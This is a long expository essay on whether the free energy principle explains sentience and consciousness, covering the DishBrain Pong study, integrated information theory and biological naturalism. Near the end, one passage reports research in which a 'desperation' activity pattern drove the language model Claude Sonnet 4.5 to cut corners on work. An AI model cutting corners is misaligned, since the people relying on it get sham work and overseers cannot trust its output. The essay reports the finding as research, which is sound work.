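The human neurons started worse than the chips with no cells and finished better than all the controls. More paddle movement doesn't explain the improvement, because the random noise moved the paddle most. But cultures didn't reliably retain what they had learned from one session to the next. The reported p-value for the human neurons' improvement, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, also makes the result look stronger than it is, because it matches a t-test that treats all 138 sessions as independent, when they came from only 11 cultures.

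A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Only cultures that received both the regular and the unpredictable stimulation improved over time. Cultures that got four seconds of silence after a miss didn't improve significantly, but they ended up ahead of cultures for which the ball just bounced on. So information about the ball's position didn't produce learning by itself.

This is decent evidence that the cultures changed their activity in response to feedback, but much weaker evidence for the free energy principle. Kagan and colleagues note that the regular bursts may have stabilised connections between neurons and the unpredictable ones disrupted them. If so, ordinary accounts of how connections change could explain the learning. They also used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a rough measure of average surprise. After they adjusted for the number of spikes, entropy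 was higher after silence than after unpredictable stimulation, yet the cultures with silent feedback learned less. They conclude that minimising entropy may be too simple an account. They also propose giving cultures stimulation that doesn't depend on what happens in the game, which would help show how much the link between action and consequence matters.

A culture that responded to the electrodes but never hit the ball would have been sentient in the 2020 sense, which doesn't require learning. Learning matters only because the team added the requirement about adaptive processes. This makes their definition stricter than the 2020 one, but neither definition requires the neurons to feel anything.

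### The dispute over the word

In March 2023, thirty scientists published *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) in *Neuron*, the journal that had published the study. They disputed the study's central claim that a layer of neurons could "display intelligent and sentient behavior". They noted that the media had covered the study enthusiastically but many scientists had reacted negatively, and they defended the scientists' reaction as legitimate.

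Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" in a "deflationary" sense, one that claims less than usual. They compared it with other technical terms in the theory, such as "belief" and "surprise" (for surprisal). They denied trying to create a media buzz and pointed out that the published paper defined sentience clearly. They conceded that they had left out some earlier work their critics had identified.

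Their comparison with "surprise" isn't quite fair. A reader who takes "surprise" in its everyday sense will soon find a formula that corrects the mistake. The Pong study has no formula that would correct a reader who thought "sentience" meant feeling, and its title used the word without a definition. The claim that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience" is startling in the ordinary sense of the word but hardly news in the technical sense, because neurons respond to electrical stimulation.

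Outside reactions to the science were warmer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the work robust and interesting, but said that these were simple circuit responses and not science-fiction intelligence. The team's press release, Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, used the more cautious phrase "something that resembles intelligence", but also stated that living neurons show more about how a brain works than AI "ever will".

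*Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* describes how disagreement over the meaning of "sentience" also makes it harder to decide what to do about organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. Some people apply the word to anything that responds to stimuli, which would include plants, while others apply it only to beings with positive and negative experiences. A rule protecting sentient tissue would cover nearly all living tissue under the first definition, but perhaps no existing organoid under the second.

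In their reply, Kagan and colleagues proposed that papers include glossaries until the field agreed on standard definitions. A year later, Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, argued that glossaries would burden readers, especially non-experts. They invited other researchers to help draw up a shared vocabulary, in which authors would say whether they were using a term for something measurable or something subjective. "Learning" would usually belong in the first group and "phenomenal consciousness" in the second, since no one yet has a robust measure of it. Labelling "sentience" this way would have prevented much of the argument.

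### Self-evidencing, sentience and consciousness

Researchers more sympathetic to the theory made a similar complaint. In *From Physics to Sentience*, Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024) commented on the path-based account, in which Friston and his co-authors use "strange particles" to describe sentient behaviour. Sheikhbahaee and colleagues say the account alludes to consciousness, with quotations from the physicists Werner Heisenberg and David Bohm, but never explains how consciousness relates to sentience. They warn against conflating sentience, consciousness and self-evidencing, which is behaving so as to gather evidence for one's own existence.

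The warning is sound because the ideas apply to different things. A thermostat can count as self-evidencing if its usual states define what it is, and it is sentient in the weak sense, but neither fact suggests that it feels cold. Someone who conflates these ideas could argue that thermostats are sentient, that sentient beings can suffer, and that thermostats can therefore suffer. Both premises can be true, but only if "sentient" changes meaning between them.

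Sheikhbahaee and colleagues say that linking sentience to particles risks implying the panpsychism that Friston and his co-authors reject. The weak definition doesn't imply panpsychism, since a particle can respond without feeling. The risk arises when readers assume the ordinary meaning, or when theorists use the weak sense in their proofs and the strong one in their conclusions. Friston and colleagues mostly avoid this in their 2020 paper by stating the weak definition at the start and saying that their mathematics doesn't settle which systems are conscious.

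Sheikhbahaee and colleagues go beyond the weak definition when they allow that self-evidencing systems can be called sentient because information has valence for them, meaning that it is good or bad for their persistence. This third sense of the word is stronger than responsiveness and weaker than experience. It fits a bacterium better than a thermostat, because a rise in sugar helps the bacterium survive, while a cold room doesn't threaten the thermostat. But if persistence only means staying in one's usual states, a cold room is bad for the thermostat too. This sense of sentience therefore needs a further condition, something like self-production, to distinguish the two. Even then, something can be bad for a bacterium without feeling bad to it.

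They think consciousness probably requires a complex network that can build an integrated model of the world. They recommend testing such proposals first on systems that are known to have experiences. Friston and his co-authors instead start with anything that has a boundary and add conditions until they reach creatures like us.

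## What has been added to reach consciousness?

A patient under general anaesthesia loses consciousness but still has a skin, a pulse and a fairly constant balance of salts, even if a machine has to help with the breathing. The patient therefore keeps both a Markov blanket and a nonequilibrium steady state, so having both isn't enough for experience. Dreamless sleep shows the same thing without drugs.

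The steady-state density can't distinguish sleep from waking, even in principle, because for anyone who sleeps every night it already includes the time spent asleep. In their 2020 paper on the origins of consciousness, Friston and colleagues conclude that the theory still applies during sleep. They reason that a sleeping brain always reconnects with its senses, so its periods of disconnection are part of the pattern it keeps revisiting. But a condition that still holds during sleep can't be what is lost when someone falls asleep.

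Friston and colleagues' account of sleep as a time when the brain only reduces complexity doesn't separate dreaming from dreamless sleep either. The belief with the least complexity is the prior. For the outer bead in the row of three, the prior is a bell curve centred on the bead's resting place, with a variance of 3/4. They think a brain's prior beliefs are richer and generate the fictional world of a dream. But a brain could presumably simplify its model with or without a dream.

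Friston and his collaborators have therefore proposed further conditions. Some are still physical in the original sense, since a physicist could check them by measuring states, influences and probabilities. Others concern computation, such as which options a system compares or what its states stand for. The conditions also address different aspects of consciousness. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, including Friston, 2024) divides consciousness research into work on contents (such as seeing a red rose), global states (such as being awake or in a coma) and the self. It also states that active inference is not in itself a theory of consciousness.

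### Comparing possible futures

In *Am I Self-Conscious?*, Friston (2018) says that a virus and a vegan both perform inference in his sense, because both return to characteristic states. On his account, natural selection does too. He thinks the vegan differs in having a model with "temporal thickness", which extends into the future. A system needs such a model to infer the consequences of its actions, because they come after the action. Natural selection operates on rival organisms that already exist, whereas a conscious creature simulates several futures and chooses among them.

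The choice again depends on expected free energy, which is the expected surprisal of an action's sensory results minus the information the action is expected to provide. Suppose the gardener thinks the greenhouse heater is equally likely to be working or broken. Going to look would settle the question and gain ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. If getting wet on the way adds 0.5 nats of surprisal, looking has an expected free energy 0.19 nats lower than staying put, so the gardener goes. If heavier rain adds 1 nat, the gardener stays. Whyte and colleagues point out that a reflex doesn't require this calculation, because a system can reduce its present free energy just by moving until its sensations match a fixed set point.

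Friston's evidence is mostly clinical. People in a coma or under anaesthesia respond only with reflexes, if at all, and he suggests that their models have become as thin as a virus's. He notes that researchers test for hidden awareness by asking unresponsive patients to imagine playing tennis, for example. This fits his view, but researchers use the task because it requires no movement. A patient who felt pain but couldn't follow the instruction would fail the test. Unresponsiveness also doesn't prove unconsciousness, since people given ketamine can lie still and later describe vivid dreams.

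Comparing possible futures does not seem to be enough for consciousness, since a satnav compares many routes and hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. It may not be necessary either, because someone who has just stubbed a toe feels pain but may not be comparing anything. Requiring only the capacity to compare futures would avoid this second problem, but it would not explain what changes in dreamless sleep, when a person presumably keeps that capacity, just as they keep the capacity to speak French.

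Physical stand-ins for temporal thickness can also be large in systems that don't plan. Friston and colleagues propose a critical time, which is roughly how long a system takes to settle back to its steady state and lose any trace of where it started. It is short for the reflex with which a sea slug withdraws its gill, and long for "politicians and pontiffs". But if the springs between the beads were a hundred times weaker, the beads would take a hundred times as long to settle, without planning anything. Friston also points to the time between visits to the same state. He has a latte in the park every morning and attends midnight mass every Christmas, while a virus has no such routines. But Halley's Comet also returns about every 76 years, and it doesn't plan either.

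A better suggestion in the 2020 paper is to distinguish models with one future trajectory from models with several, among which the system has to choose. This excludes the comet and the beads but makes the condition computational. A physicist who had measured every state of a brain would still have to show that some of those states represent actions the brain never takes.

*‘Seeing the Dark’* adds that the degree of consciousness should follow the thickness of planning, not the depth of perception, which experimenters could test by trying to vary the two separately. The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* judges that the account based on active inference alone is preliminary and still needs mechanistic detail. Whyte and colleagues also say that the framework is new in its generality, not in making unique predictions, so a model that fits an experiment on awareness may do little to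 favour active inference over its rivals.

### Blankets within blankets

Friston and colleagues also argue that some conscious systems must have a hierarchy. Someone puzzled by their own experience has a belief about a belief, in the mathematical sense. Such beliefs require a model with levels, which need Markov blankets to keep them partly independent. They conclude that any conscious system "for which a hard problem exists" must have Markov blankets within Markov blankets. The hard problem is to explain why physical processes give rise to experience. The argument doesn't cover animals that feel pain without wondering why it feels like anything, as dogs probably do.

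Nested blankets are still physical, and they are easy to make. In a row of seven beads, for example, the second and third separate the first from the rest, and the fifth and sixth separate the fourth from the seventh. An anaesthetised brain keeps its wiring, so a nested blanket that disappears under anaesthesia would have to be found in the brain's activity.

Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues (2023), in *The inner screen model of consciousness*, identify the conscious blankets by their role in selecting actions. Each part of the brain connects directly to only some of the others, so a theorist can draw blankets around single neurons, groups of neurons and progressively larger groups. They treat each blanket as a holographic screen, a term from physics for a boundary that encodes everything one side can learn about the other. The two sides take turns writing a string of bits on the screen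 and reading what the other has written. If one side writes 1011 and then reads 1001, one bit differs from what it predicted, and free energy measures this difference.

The last step is functional, and the account of consciousness depends mostly on it. The spinal neurons behind the knee-jerk reflex also help produce an action. To exclude them, "selecting" has to mean something like choosing among options, which was the previous condition.

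*How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (Fields, Albarracin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same group, starts from the suggestion that a system "experiences" whatever the world writes on its boundary. Taken literally, this rules out silent speech and mental images, which don't come from outside. So the paper proposes inner boundaries on which one part of the system writes for another. In the quantum version of the theory, such a boundary separates any two parts that are not entangled, so even a brick has many. Fields and colleagues therefore describe their conditions as necessary but not demonstrably sufficient.

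*Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* warns that the innermost blanket, or inner screen, can turn into a homunculus, a little person watching the other screens. Fields and colleagues recognise this danger and say that an observer who needs all the concepts of the whole person would explain nothing. *Multiscale integration* offers the partial answer that a set of nested blankets has only one overall model and one overall free energy. But this doesn't show that the set is a single subject of experience, since a company can publish one set of accounts for all its subsidiaries without becoming one.

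The most useful part of the 2025 paper may be a model that Fields and colleagues build as a baseline to improve on. The model plans by computing expected free energies and controls its own attention, but on their account it has no imaginative experience. They compare it to a person with complete aphantasia, who can't form mental images in any of the senses. People with aphantasia plan well, so comparing futures is a different ability from picturing them.

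### Inferring one's own actions

Strange particles, whose actions affect their internal states only by way of their senses, appear to infer those actions as well as the external states. Friston and colleagues express this with a generalised free energy. If s, a, μ and η stand for whole sensory, active, internal and external paths, and I for surprisal, then

G(s, μ) = I(s, μ) + D[q_μ(η, a) ‖ p(η, a | s)]

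In the ordinary version, the belief q covers only η. Here it also covers a, and Friston and colleagues say that this gives the particle apparent agency and a sense of selfhood.

This is an odd sort of selfhood, because it doesn't include awareness of being an agent. They give the example of a fish that seems, to an observer, to be hunting for food. The fish itself "believes" that the water happens to carry it towards things it can eat. They say a fish could learn that it controls these events, but they expect that being aware of itself as the agent would require further structure, such as beliefs about how uncertain its beliefs are.

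Two simulations illustrate the idea. In one, six internal variables become active in turn, each drawing a simulated finger towards a different place, so that the arm produces something like handwriting. One variable responds to down-strokes but not up-strokes, both when the system writes and when it is only shown writing. In the other, a simulated eye makes eight movements over a picture of a face while the system works out whether the face is upright, inverted or rotated. The eye moves to wherever looking is expected to yield the most information and, like real eyes, avoids going straight back to places it has just examined. But the researchers wrote the pattern generator and the rule for choosing where to look into the simulations, so the results show that these equations can imitate such behaviour, but not that the wiring of a strange particle produces it.

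The condition is physical, but a thermostat meets it too. Sheikhbahaee and colleagues object that not everything that refers to itself is conscious, even though conscious brains do refer to themselves. Friston and colleagues could answer that only strange particles with long time horizons matter, but they say they deliberately left the timescale vague, so that it covers everything from a cell following a chemical trail to curiosity.

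### Needs that are felt

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms starts from feelings instead of perception or planning. He and Friston set out the idea in *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (2018), and Solms developed it in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019). Solms argues that affect, which includes hunger, pain and relief, is the most basic form of consciousness and arises from an extended kind of homeostasis in the upper brainstem. He proposes that in unpredictable situations, an organism feels a rise in expected uncertainty as unpleasant and a fall as pleasant.

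Solms's mechanism depends on precision, the confidence attached to a signal. In a simple model, an error e with precision π adds ½πe² to free energy. Suppose an animal's water is 2 units below its set point, with a precision of 1, and its rest is 3 units below, with a precision of 0.2. Thirst contributes 2 nats and tiredness 0.9, so the animal drinks. If the precision of the tiredness signal rises to 1, tiredness contributes 4.5 nats and the animal lies down. Solms thinks feelings let a creature set such priorities when no reflex is adequate. Friston and colleagues also see precision as the link between their physics and his neuropsychology.

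Quite small injuries to the upper brainstem can cause a coma, while some children born with almost no cerebral cortex still wake, sleep and show what looks like delight and distress. But this behaviour doesn't prove that they feel either emotion. The brainstem might also be necessary for consciousness without being where it arises, just as a television needs a power supply but the picture forms elsewhere.

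Breathing fits Solms's account rather well. The brainstem adjusts a sleeping person's breathing without any feeling, whereas someone trapped in a smoky room feels a desperate need for air and has to decide what to do. So homeostasis alone is not enough for consciousness, and Solms doesn't claim it is. He adds the weighing of needs under uncertainty. But a robot vacuum cleaner can do this too, by weighing its battery level against an unfinished floor and estimating how far it is from the charger, and there is little reason to think it feels hungry. Solms's supporters may reply that nothing is at stake for the vacuum cleaner, which raises the question of whether a conscious system must be alive.

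Temperature, oxygen and salt are physical quantities, so this account looks closer to physics than one based on planning. But weighing the organism's needs is computational. Solms also claims that the organism *feels* the result, though he doesn't derive this from the equations.

### A model that knows it exists

In 2018, Friston suggested how a brain might come to notice its own beliefs. In a hierarchical model, each level passes the next only a summary of a probability distribution, such as its mean and variance. A higher level can then adjust how the lower ones form beliefs without any bodily movement, and he calls this "mental action". *What Is Consciousness?* similarly describes counterfactual depth as enabling an organism to model itself.

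Ruben Laukkonen, Friston and Shamil Chandaria build a full theory from this sort of recursion in *A Beautiful Loop* (2025). They propose three conditions:

- The system simulates a world, which sets the limits of what it can know or act on.
- Inferences compete to enter this simulation, and the winners are those that fit together and reduce uncertainty in the long run.
- The system shares its beliefs recursively throughout the hierarchy, so that its model of the world includes the knowledge that the model exists. They call this epistemic depth.

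They propose that epistemic depth comes from a "hyper-model" that predicts and controls the precision of every layer at once. For example, someone reading a novel on a train might lower the precision of sounds in the carriage and raise that of the story, and could also notice having done so. They distinguish this from thinking about oneself, because the self-knowledge is supposed to involve the whole model, not just the part that represents the person. Their account can therefore include meditators who report awareness with almost no content and no sense of self.

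Such reports are interesting evidence about the variety of experience, but only people with good memories and some training can give them. Ordinary dreams are harder for the theory to explain, because they may be vivid even though the dreamer usually has no idea that the scene is a simulation. Laukkonen and his co-authors can say that epistemic depth comes in degrees and that even an ordinary dream has some, but they would then need a way to measure it without asking the dreamer. Conversely, a weather service could run software that predicts the reliability of all its forecasting models, including the predicting software, and reweights them every hour. It would have a world model, competition and some recursion. If it lacks epistemic depth, Laukkonen and his co-authors have to explain why, and their explanation will be about how the software computes, because the three conditions don't include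 energy flow or a steady state.

### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, mainly the work of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, also defines consciousness mathematically, but it starts from experience. According to its five axioms, every experience exists for its subject, has structure, is specific, is unified and has definite limits. The theory then sets out what a physical system must be like to have such experience. To calculate its central quantity, Φ (phi), a theorist works out how far a system's parts constrain one another's past and future states, and how much of this constraint would be lost by cutting the system where the cut does least damage.

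The 2020 paper informally matches each axiom to a feature of systems with Markov blankets, but some of the matches are weak. For instance, Friston and colleagues say that the belief a system encodes is unified because it is a single probability distribution, however many dimensions it has. Two coins tossed in separate rooms also have a single joint distribution, which gives each of the four results a probability of 1/4, but nobody would call the pair unified. The matches also apply to any system with a suitable blanket, awake or not.

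In integrated information theory, only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious, whereas a Markov blanket at one scale doesn't exclude others inside or around it. Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023), in *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, think this difference could be useful, because nested blankets run from molecules up to social groups and cities, and Φ, the theory's measure of integration, might identify the level at which consciousness occurs.

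Friston and colleagues had also raised the possibility that minimising free energy maximises Φ. Olesen and colleagues took a first step towards testing this with "animats", simulated creatures that each have two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. An animat slides along the bottom of a grid 16 squares wide and 36 high while a block falls diagonally, and it has to catch blocks of some widths and avoid others. The researchers bred 150 separate lineages for 60,000 generations:

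| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Lineages | 50 | 100 |
| Ended with perfect performance | 34 | 8 |
| Ended with an average Φ of zero | 10 | 6 |
| Highest Φ at the end | 2.49 | 4.11 |

Animats have no explicit model of the world, so the researchers couldn't calculate their free energy directly. They instead estimated surprisal by comparing what an animat sensed at each moment with what perfect performers sensed at the same stage of the same kind of trial.

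Over the generations, Φ rose on average while surprisal fell, as the conjecture suggests, though both changes accompanied better performance. Within a single trial, the two tended to change at the same moment, usually when the block first came into view. A regression confirmed that larger changes in one went with larger changes in the other (β = 0.123). But they didn't reliably move in opposite directions. At the end of the hard task, Φ and surprisal were positively correlated in 5,611 trials (nearly half), negatively correlated in 4,489 and roughly uncorrelated in 1,532. The changes may coincide only because seeing a block alters an animat's internal state, on which Φ depends.

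Φ is closer to a physical definition than most of the conditions above, because it depends on a system's internal causal structure and not on what its states represent. Two systems can behave identically, and so seem to hold the same Bayesian beliefs, but have different values of Φ. A supporter of integrated information theory would say that their experiences differ, while someone who defines consciousness by inference would have to disagree. Behavioural experiments can't settle this, and calculating Φ becomes impractical for networks of more than about ten elements.

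*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) proposes a formal link between the theories. The maximum-calibre method assigns probabilities to a system's possible histories by choosing the most random distribution that fits the known constraints. Kearney defines information as the difference between this distribution and what the system does. Suppose a device prints three digits, each 0 or 1. With no other constraints, the method gives all eight sequences equal probability. If the device always repeats its first digit, only 000 and 111 are possible, and one natural measure of the difference is ln(8/2), or 1.39 nats. Kearney derives the building blocks of Φ from this definition and connects it to active inference through an existing result that relates free energy to entropy maximisation.

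Kearney also cites an experiment on cultured neurons in which Φ correlated strongly (ρ = 0.879) with Bayesian surprise, the amount by which evidence changes a belief. If both theories rest on the same mathematics, researchers could translate results between them more safely. But physicists also use entropy maximisation to describe gases, so a shared derivation wouldn't show that a system that minimises free energy has experience.

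### A physical difference between waking and sleep

Integrated information theory has also inspired a practical test, in which a researcher sends a magnetic pulse into someone's brain and measures how complex the electrical response is. This index is typically high in people who are awake or dreaming and low in dreamless sleep and under many anaesthetics. Kearney notes that it has helped doctors predict which uncommunicative patients will recover. The index doesn't measure Φ, but unlike a Markov blanket and a steady state, it changes when someone loses consciousness.

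Some researchers explain this in terms of distance from equilibrium. At equilibrium, a system's spontaneous fluctuations predict how it will respond to a small push, a result called the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. Kearney describes evidence that brains violate the theorem in conscious states, and a theory that consciousness occurs when the brain is far from equilibrium. A physical definition needs this kind of addition because it involves no representations or options. But a sleeping brain is also out of equilibrium, so the difference would have to be one of degree. The driven beads also violate the theorem. The outer and middle beads fluctuate together, so at equilibrium a push on the outer one would shift the middle one, but when the beads are driven, the middle one doesn't respond.

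## Must a conscious system be alive?

An animal that misjudges its need for water may die, while a robot vacuum cleaner that misjudges its battery level just stops until someone plugs it in. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think this difference helps to explain why the animal feels thirst and the vacuum cleaner feels nothing. In their view, experience depends on having something at stake, as living things do.

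Being alive might be sufficient for experience, or only necessary. In 1892 the biologist Ernst Haeckel gave the name "biopsychism" to the view that all organisms feel. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Seth (2025) defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Neither view implies the other, because a biopsychist can allow that some lifeless robots feel too, and Seth doesn't claim that bacteria do.

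### From stakes to feeling

The philosopher Evan Thompson developed much of the argument from stakes in *Mind in Life* (2007). In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), he restates the argument and asks whether it shows that living things feel. He starts with a self-producing system whose processes depend on one another to keep going. To survive in changing conditions, the system also needs what Ezequiel Di Paolo calls adaptivity, the ability to register whether conditions are moving it towards or away from the point at which it would fall apart, and to respond accordingly. A swimming bacterium has this ability. Thompson concludes that the bacterium's surroundings have value for it, and calls its activity "sense-making".

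Regulation doesn't follow from self-production alone. Thompson notes that some synthetic vesicles produce their own membranes but have no internal metabolism or directed behaviour. They also lack adaptivity.

The step from regulation to value is more convincing. Suppose a bacterium has stored enough energy for 60 minutes and the food around it replaces half of what it uses, so it can survive for 120 minutes. If it uses 5 minutes' worth of stored energy to reach a patch that replaces three quarters of what it uses, it can then survive for 220. It is reasonable to say that food is good for the bacterium, and not just in an observer's opinion, because the bacterium detects the difference between the patches and acts on it. A sceptic may object that this measures survival, not value, and that a stone also lasts longer in some places than in others, but a stone doesn't detect the difference or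 act on it.

The calculation would give the same result if the bacterium felt nothing. Thompson recognises this problem. He finds the case that all organisms feel plausible, but concedes that responding to value differs from experiencing something as pleasant or unpleasant. He also thinks the case for restricting feeling to animals is inconclusive.

Even a complete version of this argument would show only that all living things feel. Thompson deliberately sets aside the question of artificial sentience. Excluding lifeless systems requires a further premise, that nothing can have experiences unless something matters to it. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, attribute this premise to theorists who ground consciousness in the self-maintenance of organisms. It is plausible for thirst, but less so for the sight of a grey wall, which may not matter to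 the person looking at it. Those theorists can answer that only a creature to which some things matter could have even a neutral experience, but they would have to argue for that separately.

### Regulating a living body

Seth's argument starts from experience rather than cells. He thinks that we perceive the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The brain also uses signals from the heart, gut and blood to make guesses about the body, and it uses these guesses mainly to control the body. For example, an expected blood sugar level can work as a set point, which the body then acts to reach. Seth thinks this explains why experiences differ in character. In his view, sight presents objects in space because its function is to find out what is there, and emotions feel good or bad because their function is to keep the body alive.

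This is a good explanation of why feelings are positive or negative, but it assumes that there are feelings. Predictive control also isn't unique to living bodies, since a thermostat that uses weather forecasts has it.

Seth argues that an organism works to stay alive at every level, including that of single cells. Each neuron has to maintain itself, and some of its electrical spikes may help prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so the same spike could both carry a signal and protect the cell. A transistor's switching, by contrast, does not help maintain the transistor.

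He uses the free energy principle to connect metabolism, which minimises thermodynamic free energy, with perception, which minimises variational free energy. He suggests that these are in some physical sense the same process, though he notes that the meaning of this equivalence is still disputed. He cites Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. This implies that inference requires energy, but not that inference and metabolism are the same process. The driven and undriven beads, for example, have the same variational free energy, but only the driven ones need a continuous supply of energy.

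Self-production also continues under general anaesthesia, since the patient's cells go on making enzymes and membranes. So its loss can't be what makes the patient unconscious, although experience might still require it. The biochemist Nick Lane has proposed a closer link between life and experience, based on electric fields. Cells maintain about 150 millivolts across membranes about 5 nanometres thick, a field of 30 million volts per metre. Lane suggests that this field gives even a bacterium a sort of reading of its own condition. He thinks that in animals the fields produced by mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's usable energy, may influence neurons, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate these fields.

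If Lane is right, part of metabolism does change when someone loses consciousness. Experimenters could check whether every drug that ends consciousness disrupts the fields, and whether disrupting them by other means also ends consciousness. But even a perfect match might mean only that neurons need healthy mitochondria to do whatever produces experience.

### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that consciousness needs life may mean that a conscious system must maintain itself, or that it must be made of a certain kind of material. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, separate these claims in a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious. The framework describes any system at five levels: its behaviour, its computations, the causal structure of its parts, its self-maintenance, and its interaction with its environment. Theories of consciousness differ over which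 level matters, and they can also restrict which materials can realise the organisation at that level.

The weak claim is that experience depends only on organisation, but that in fact only living things can have the right organisation. Powered flight was once similar, because only animals could do it until engineers built aircraft that really flew. The strong claim is that metabolism is itself part of what experience consists of. This would make experience more like digestion, since even an accurate computer model of a stomach doesn't break down any food.

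The weak claim depends on what engineers can build. Seth's evidence for it includes an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide, a signalling molecule, passes freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements for neurons would have to detect it, or some substitute for it, at an impractically large number of places. Kleiner, however, argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If he is right, consciousness may depend on some of these properties without depending on life.

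The strong claim, which Seth leans towards, is hard to state. If "metabolism" means the carbon chemistry of familiar cells, Seth rejects the claim, because he allows that life could have another chemistry. If it means any process by which a system uses energy to make and repair its own parts, then metabolism is a kind of organisation, and the strong claim becomes more like the weak one. Seth accepts that apparently intrinsic properties of living matter may be patterns of organisation at a finer scale, but says that life would still matter. Chandaria and colleagues admit that their framework, which separates an organisation from its material, can only approximate a view that denies any clear separation.

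### What a running computer lacks

The free energy principle doesn't help biological naturalists rule out conscious computers. A laptop that draws 20 watts at a steady temperature gives off 20 watts of heat, and in a room at 27°C it produces about 5 × 10²¹ nats of entropy every second. If its workload is steady, the statistics of its voltages are steady too. The laptop is therefore in a nonequilibrium steady state, and unlike the stone on warm ground, it loses its pattern of activity when the flow of energy stops.

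A computer has a boundary too. Its keyboard, microphone and network socket can be sensory states, and its display, speaker and fan can be active ones. This boundary may not screen off the inside perfectly, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory without affecting any of them. But gamma rays pass through a cell's membrane in the same way, so a requirement strict enough to exclude the computer for this reason would exclude cells as well.

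*Steam-engine naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, objects to his use of the free energy principle and related ideas to rule out artificial consciousness. One contributor to *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that anyone who accepts the principle should think language models *more* likely to be conscious. Neither conclusion follows from the principle, because it also applies to thermostats and perhaps pebbles. Excluding a laptop requires some other reason, such as its causal structure or the fact that it doesn't make its own parts.

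### Simulating and persisting

The philosopher Wiese (2024), in *Artificial consciousness*, looks for such a reason in the physics of systems that minimise free energy. He assumes that certain computations are sufficient for consciousness in living organisms, and asks what else a machine performing them might need. He finds four features that conscious organisms have and ordinary computers mostly lack:

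| Feature | What it means in an organism | Should a conscious machine need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The body's particular structure strongly constrains its computations | Probably not |
| Energy | The computations use relatively little energy | No |
| Causal flow | The physical states that encode beliefs interact in the way the theory describes | Plausibly |
| Existence | The organism persists partly because of its computations | Perhaps, but this may be too strong |

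Wiese thinks consciousness may have evolved several times in different kinds of body, so it probably doesn't depend closely on the details of any one of them. Natural selection explains why animals are efficient, but an inefficient machine might still be conscious.

A simulation of the three beads shows what he means by causal flow. In syrup, the middle bead pulls on the inner one. In an ordinary computer, the middle bead's position b and the inner bead's position μ are numbers in memory. To move the inner bead, the processor fetches both numbers, works out b − 2μ and writes a new value for μ. The part of the memory that holds b never acts directly on the part that holds μ, because every influence passes through the processor. The simulation has the right equations, but cause and effect follow a different pattern inside the computer.

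The simulation also lacks the feature Wiese calls existence. If a mistake in the program sent the simulated beads off to infinity, the computer would keep running, whereas an organism that stopped minimising free energy for long enough would die. Wiese sees that requiring this feature would capture the intuition that conscious beings have something at stake, but he says the requirement would need further justification, which he doesn't try to give.

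Wiese's case for requiring the right causal flow begins with John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Defenders of simulation reply that it makes the *simulated* people wet, so whether it counts as rain depends on whether the observer is inside or outside the simulation. Wiese answers that consciousness can't depend on an observer's point of view. He suggests asking instead whether someone could remove the hardware that realises the agent and install it in a body without changing its internal structure. This is possible in principle for a brain in a vat or a brain made of silicon neurons. It isn't possible for an agent in a computer that also simulates the agent's surroundings, because both run on the same processor, so there is no separate hardware to remove.

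The removal test doesn't quite match the condition it is meant to support. Suppose one computer simulates only the brain, and a second simulates the world and sends signals to the first through a cable. An engineer could unplug the first computer and install it in a robot. That computer would pass the test, although every influence inside it would still go through a processor.

It is also unclear what counts as direct influence. Two beads joined by a spring influence each other through the spring, and most neurons that communicate do so through chemicals in the gap between them. Wiese could reply that each spring or gap connects particular neighbours, whereas a central processor connects everything to everything else. That is a real physical difference, but he admits he has no conclusive argument that it matters to consciousness.

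The right causal flow doesn't require life either. A row of four beads has it, and Wiese thinks computers that don't separate memory from processing might have it too. In a statement from Ruhr University Bochum (2024), he says artificial systems could in principle have the features he describes. His argument therefore gives a possible reason to doubt that a simulation on an ordinary computer is conscious, but no reason to think a conscious machine must be alive.

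### Functionalist replies

Functionalists think that mental states depend on how a system is organised and what it does, not on what it is made of. Computational functionalists add that the right computations are enough for mental states. They can accept that human feelings evolved to keep bodies alive and still deny that all experience has to work this way.

Chandaria and colleagues discuss research that found patterns of activity corresponding to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The desperation pattern drove the model to cut corners, while the calm pattern supported careful work. A computational functionalist may count this as some evidence of experience. Someone who grounds feeling in self-maintenance won't, because the model's existence doesn't depend on whether it passes a coding test. In the framework's illustrative assessments, the probability that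 current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. Chandaria and colleagues warn against reading this as a measured range, and much of the difference comes from which level someone thinks is critical.

Functionalists also reply to the simulated rainstorm that a simulated calculator really adds, so a simulation of a computation is itself a computation. Seth agrees, but points out that this helps their case only if consciousness is a computation, which is the question at issue. The comparison with rain doesn't settle that question either, because it works only if consciousness is more like rain than like adding.

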